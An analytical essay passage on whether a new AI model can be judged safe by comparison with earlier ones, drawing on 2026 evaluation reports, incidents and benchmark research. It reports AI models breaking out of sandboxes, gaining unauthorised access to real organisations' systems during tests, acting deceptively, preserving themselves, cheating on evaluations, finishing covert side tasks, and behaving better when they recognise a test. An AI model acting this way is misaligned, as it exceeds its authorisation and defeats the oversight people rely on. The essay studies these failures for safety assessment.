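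METR reviewed the August report in the autumn. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR also said that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In 2025, too, METR had accepted the conclusion but criticised the reasoning behind it. A reviewer can reasonably do this, but the conclusion then depends partly on the reviewer's own reasons for confidence, which readers need to know.

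### How far behaviour can shift between neighbouring models

The continuity argument depends on a model's dispositions changing slowly from one version to the next, and sometimes they do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported how often three Claude models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2, so the first rate would have been a close prediction of the second.

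For Mythos 5, released in June, the rate was 39%. As a prediction for Mythos 5.2, that would have been more than twelve times too high. Mythos 5 was the poorer predictor despite its similar name, so a developer can't choose a reference model by its place in a product line.

This change was an improvement, and improvements should be more common than declines because developers try to make their models behave better. A developer who assumed that Mythos 5.2 was no worse than Mythos 5 on this test would have erred on the side of caution. But if training can cut the rate to a twelfth, it can presumably also raise it unintentionally. The low rate is also slightly less reassuring because suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models.

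OpenAI found a change for the worse when it tested a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Its number suggests that GPT-6.1 is a minor revision of GPT-6, the sort of model for which a developer would most like to rely on an earlier assessment.

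Anthropic's reports contain smaller examples. Opus 4 took extreme actions to preserve itself in contrived scenarios more often than earlier models, though still rarely. Opus 4.6 was about as well aligned overall as the best recent models, but it was significantly better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. It was also more willing to manipulate or deceive other AI agents in one test where it was told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. An overall score can stay level while some behaviours improve and others worsen.

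These cases show that a developer can't assume a new model differs only slightly from an earlier one without measuring the difference, and a developer who has measured the new model's behaviour has less need of the comparison. The cases don't show how often large shifts happen, because shelved models are more likely to make news than uneventful updates, and three rates from one test are a small sample.

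### Would anyone have noticed?

Even when two models are very similar, a clean record with the older one is useful only if people would have noticed misbehaviour. Let $m$ be the chance, before anyone looks at the record, that the old model has a dangerous disposition. Let $d$ be the chance that people would have detected it by now if so. If a safe model always produces a clean record, then after seeing one the chance that the old model is dangerous is

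$$\frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)}$$

Suppose that $m$ is 10%. If detection was 90% likely, the clean record reduces the chance of danger to about 1%. If detection was only 10% likely, the chance is still about 9%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from years of uneventful use.

The developer then has to apply the result to the new model. Suppose the new model either shares the old one's disposition or is a fresh case with the original 10% chance of being dangerous. The invented numbers below show how the two doubts combine.

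| Chance that people would have noticed | Old model is dangerous despite a clean record | New model is dangerous, if 90% likely to share the old disposition | New model is dangerous, if 50% likely to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.5% |

Similarity to earlier models matters a great deal if detection is good, and in that case Anthropic was right to discount the argument for Mythos Preview. It hardly matters if detection is poor, because the earlier models' record then provides little reassurance about any model. A bigger jump in capability can weaken both similarity and detection, since a more capable model is less like its predecessor and may also be better at avoiding notice.

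Anthropic recognised that, in the extreme case, a model with bad goals might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid being caught, which would put $d$ close to zero. The company replied that models up to Opus 4.6 weren't capable enough to follow such a strategy without some visible failures. This is a good argument for models that make such mistakes, but it becomes weaker as models improve.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some direct evidence about detection. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them while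 preparing material for METR.

The incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally made its assigned target unusable, tried eight times to leave the exercise, and then looked for another way to finish it. It broke into a real organisation's machine, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. It apparently mistook the machine for part of the exercise throughout.

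In February, a month after this incident, Anthropic reported that it had detected nothing that could conceivably involve a model pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. In April, its case for Mythos Preview relied partly on the lack of warning signs from earlier models, including Opus 4.6. Both statements were about what the company had seen and may have been accurate. But an intrusion had taken place and was recorded in the transcript, and nobody at Anthropic knew about it for about seven months.

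The other incidents also went unnoticed for some time. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office says that one from April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents.

The incidents are weaker evidence against the continuity argument than they first appear. Anthropic uses the argument mainly to show that its models have no coherent hidden goals, meaning goals they pursue consistently and conceal, and none of the accounts describes a model with such a goal. The models tried too hard to finish an assigned exercise and reasoned carelessly about whether its targets were real. Anthropic had already said in February that its case for ruling out misbehaviour limited to particular situations was weaker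 than its case for ruling out hidden goals. Misbehaviour may also be easier to detect in ordinary use than in these tests, because millions of people use the models and many report strange behaviour.

Still, these acts were conspicuous, and the models made no great effort to conceal them. A company that can overlook such acts for months should assign a lower $d$ to subtle or rare behaviour. Anthropic had missed smaller things in earlier assessments. Tests after the release of Opus 4 showed that in long conversations the model became too encouraging towards simulated users with delusions, which a lighter check before release had largely missed. A test of Opus 4.6 not designed to measure alignment also found mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have expected from its main alignment assessment.

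Anthropic replied that the January incident worried it less than the other three because the model had repeatedly tried to stop, and that many of the behaviours involved "have changed considerably as our training has evolved across model generations". It has also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently. The fall from 39% to about 3% in the sandbox test supports the claim that behaviour has changed. But if training changes behaviour considerably from one generation to the next, both the faults and the good conduct of an old model are weaker evidence about the new one, so a company that gives this reply can't also rely heavily on continuity between models.

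## Does AI capability change gradually enough for comparison to work?

A developer who treats a new model as covered by an older model's risk analysis usually checks that the new model's test scores are only slightly higher, then assumes that a small increase in measured capability means a small increase in risk. That assumption fails if capability can jump from one model to the next, or if the tests miss a large change.

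### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers began to argue about sudden jumps in ability as they made language models larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and then the scores rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

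Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

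Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. Later work partly supported them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. This was true even when the scoring gave partial credit, so the choice of metric can't explain every jump.

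Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, their result is only partly reassuring. Scores that give partial credit help predict what the next model will do. But an attacker gains nothing from a nearly correct program that doesn't run, so the all-or-nothing score may be a better measure of the risk.

### How small improvements add up over many steps

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing it is $p^n$. For a task of 20 steps:

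| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, a tester who measures single steps sees a nine-point improvement, while one who measures the whole task sees success become nearly seven times as common. The whole-task test can also miss a model that is getting close to succeeding. At 80% per step, a tester who runs the task 50 times has a 56% chance of never seeing it succeed.

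As tasks get longer, a model's success rate falls more slowly than it would if every extra minute carried the same risk of failure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%. With a constant risk per minute, a model with 80% success at 27 minutes would have only 9% at 4 hours 49 minutes. The actual decline is probably slower because a model can notice and repair some of its mistakes, and because some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length. The estimate is rough, since the test had only 14 samples.

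OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the same kind of progress on the company's own research work. Its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The rate rose by a larger factor on the longer tasks, as the formula predicts, but it didn't go from near 0% to near 100% in either group. These rates are averages over many tasks, and they can rise steadily while particular tasks go from impossible to easy.

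### A model seven months ahead of the trend

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to exploit them. Sceptics suspected that the company was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI examined the two abilities separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. At one release every two months, seven months of progress would normally be spread over three or four models.

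The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could secure their software. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also supplying up to $100 million worth of free use, so people were searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the new model. Separating the model's skill from the extra effort would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

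*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports continued improvement on single challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Small gains on each step would produce this pattern. Epoch AI notes that in one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and no other model completed it. Ten attempts are too few to show that the earlier models couldn't do it. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

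The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had crossed a frightening threshold. Fox also saw a threshold effect in *5 Takes on Mythos*. A model can follow the trend and still cross a threshold, because the threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

The delay between the disclosure of a flaw and the first working attack partly protects software users. Suppose users take 14 days to install a fix. They are safe if attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, and still safe if better tools cut that to 20. If the time falls to five days, they are exposed for nine. Both changes would appear on the index as gradual improvements, but only the second removes the users' protection. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force companies to fix flaws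 much faster.

### A faster pace of improvement

If one model is unusually capable, its developer can assess it from scratch. If the pace of improvement rises, however, every later comparison spans a larger gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

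Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw results for unreleased models. METR based its public figure on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

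The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should.

The same data could also reflect a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Thezvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

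Dprkay puts METR's recent trend at 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If a new model came out every two months, the typical gap between consecutive models would have grown from about 2.5 points to 4.8. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the original index correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If this rule of thumb holds for Anthropic's version of the index, each new model used to handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as its predecessor could, and now handles tasks nearly twice as long. A rule that lets developers compare models released within a fixed number of months would therefore allow comparisons across larger capability gaps than before, without being changed.

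Faster progress on the same index is a change of degree. It would become a change in kind if models took over the research that improves them, because people would then no longer set the pace or check each step. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

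In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson thinks that a moderate rise in the index recently greatly increased the amount of useful research work models could do. If so, equal steps on the index don't have equal effects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it still rated the catastrophic risk as low.

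A single index also averages over very uneven abilities. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. In November, METR extended its own tests to longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

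Naam objects more generally that benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. From data published by the companies, he calculates that models are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By that measure, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because his figures include an adjustment for badly specified tasks, and because people who know a field well do its tasks faster than METR's testers. But he also argues that the gap is growing. If so, a large improvement on the benchmarks may be a much smaller one in practice.

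### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level hacking exercises from four competitions. The exercises were recent in 2024 and varied widely in difficulty, but Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview essentially saturated the benchmark. On SCONE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in programs that handle cryptocurrency, Epoch AI lists the model's score as 100%, so even a much more capable model could not score higher.

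The usual statistical model of test scores shows why the top of the scale is uninformative. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

where $a$ is the model's ability and $b$ the difficulty of the question. Take a test of 50 questions with difficulty zero. If a model's ability rises from −1 to 1, its expected score rises from about 13 to 37. If ability rises by the same amount from 4 to 6, the expected score goes from 49.1 to 49.9, and nobody could tell that improvement from luck. A new model could therefore pass the EU Code's benchmark test after an improvement that would have been obvious on a harder test.

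Something close to this happened with Mythos Preview, which at first looked as capable as GPT-5.5 because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated. Newer, harder benchmarks then showed a large gap. Some of the early comparisons had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and the version released to companies in April was much stronger.

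A benchmark can be saturated at a score well below 100%. In ExploitGym, one of the harder benchmarks, models try to take control of a program through each of 898 real flaws. Its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum. A developer who didn't know that could think a model scoring 65% still had plenty of room to improve.

Harder tests make it possible to compare new models again, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that their scores aren't comparable with those from the old tests. The developer therefore has to keep the reference model available and run it on the new test too. Cheating is another source of error. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, for example by exploiting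 the test environment instead of doing the task. Cheating that inflates the new model's score makes the developer more cautious than necessary, but if it inflates the reference model's score, a more dangerous model can appear no more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with comparing behaviour is that misbehaviour may be getting harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of models before release, several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In the paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A newer model could therefore appear to behave better than its predecessor only because monitors catch it less often. A model may also act differently when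 it recognises a test.

Anthropic's models have shown increasing signs of recognising tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity and counted the audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The two sets of percentages can't be combined into one trend, because the first covers mentions of being tested and the second covers apparent effects on the model's choices.

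Cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much test awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. This effect can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and recognises a test 10% of the time, while the new one misbehaves in 20% and recognises a test 90% of the time. If both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 9% and 2%. The new model then looks more than four times as safe, even though it misbehaves twice as often in real situations.

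Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. This is encouraging for comparisons, which need only the right order, but the study covers one kind of behaviour at one company.

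A model's high rate of suspicion during tests is also hard to interpret without knowing its rate in ordinary use. If the model suspects a test just as often during real work, it cannot reliably behave well only when watched. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore built a test environment realistic enough that none of the models tried could reliably distinguish it from real use. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers would have to recheck its realism for each new model.

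AISI had this difficulty when it compared successive Claude models. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that recognising the test had changed their behaviour. AISI also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, a difference that a developer who knew only about spontaneous attempts would have missed.

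### From capability to harm

Better tests would still leave the size of the harm unknown. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, notes that even a model below the frontier can be dangerous. METR considers what a model could do (means), whether it might try (motive) and whether safeguards would let it succeed (opportunity). A capability benchmark measures only the means. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside four leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, but lacked the means to make those operations hard to shut down.

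The same improvement in a model's test scores can matter a little or a lot, depending on the defences. An attacker whose model completes a 20-step attack 12% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. If the attacker can make those attempts unnoticed and at no expense, raising the model's success rate to 82% adds little to that chance. If the defenders notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, the same improvement makes a successful attack nearly seven times as likely.

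AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, but Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Epoch AI's count of recorded flaws comes from real software, but it would not include a successful attack on a flaw that nobody had reported.
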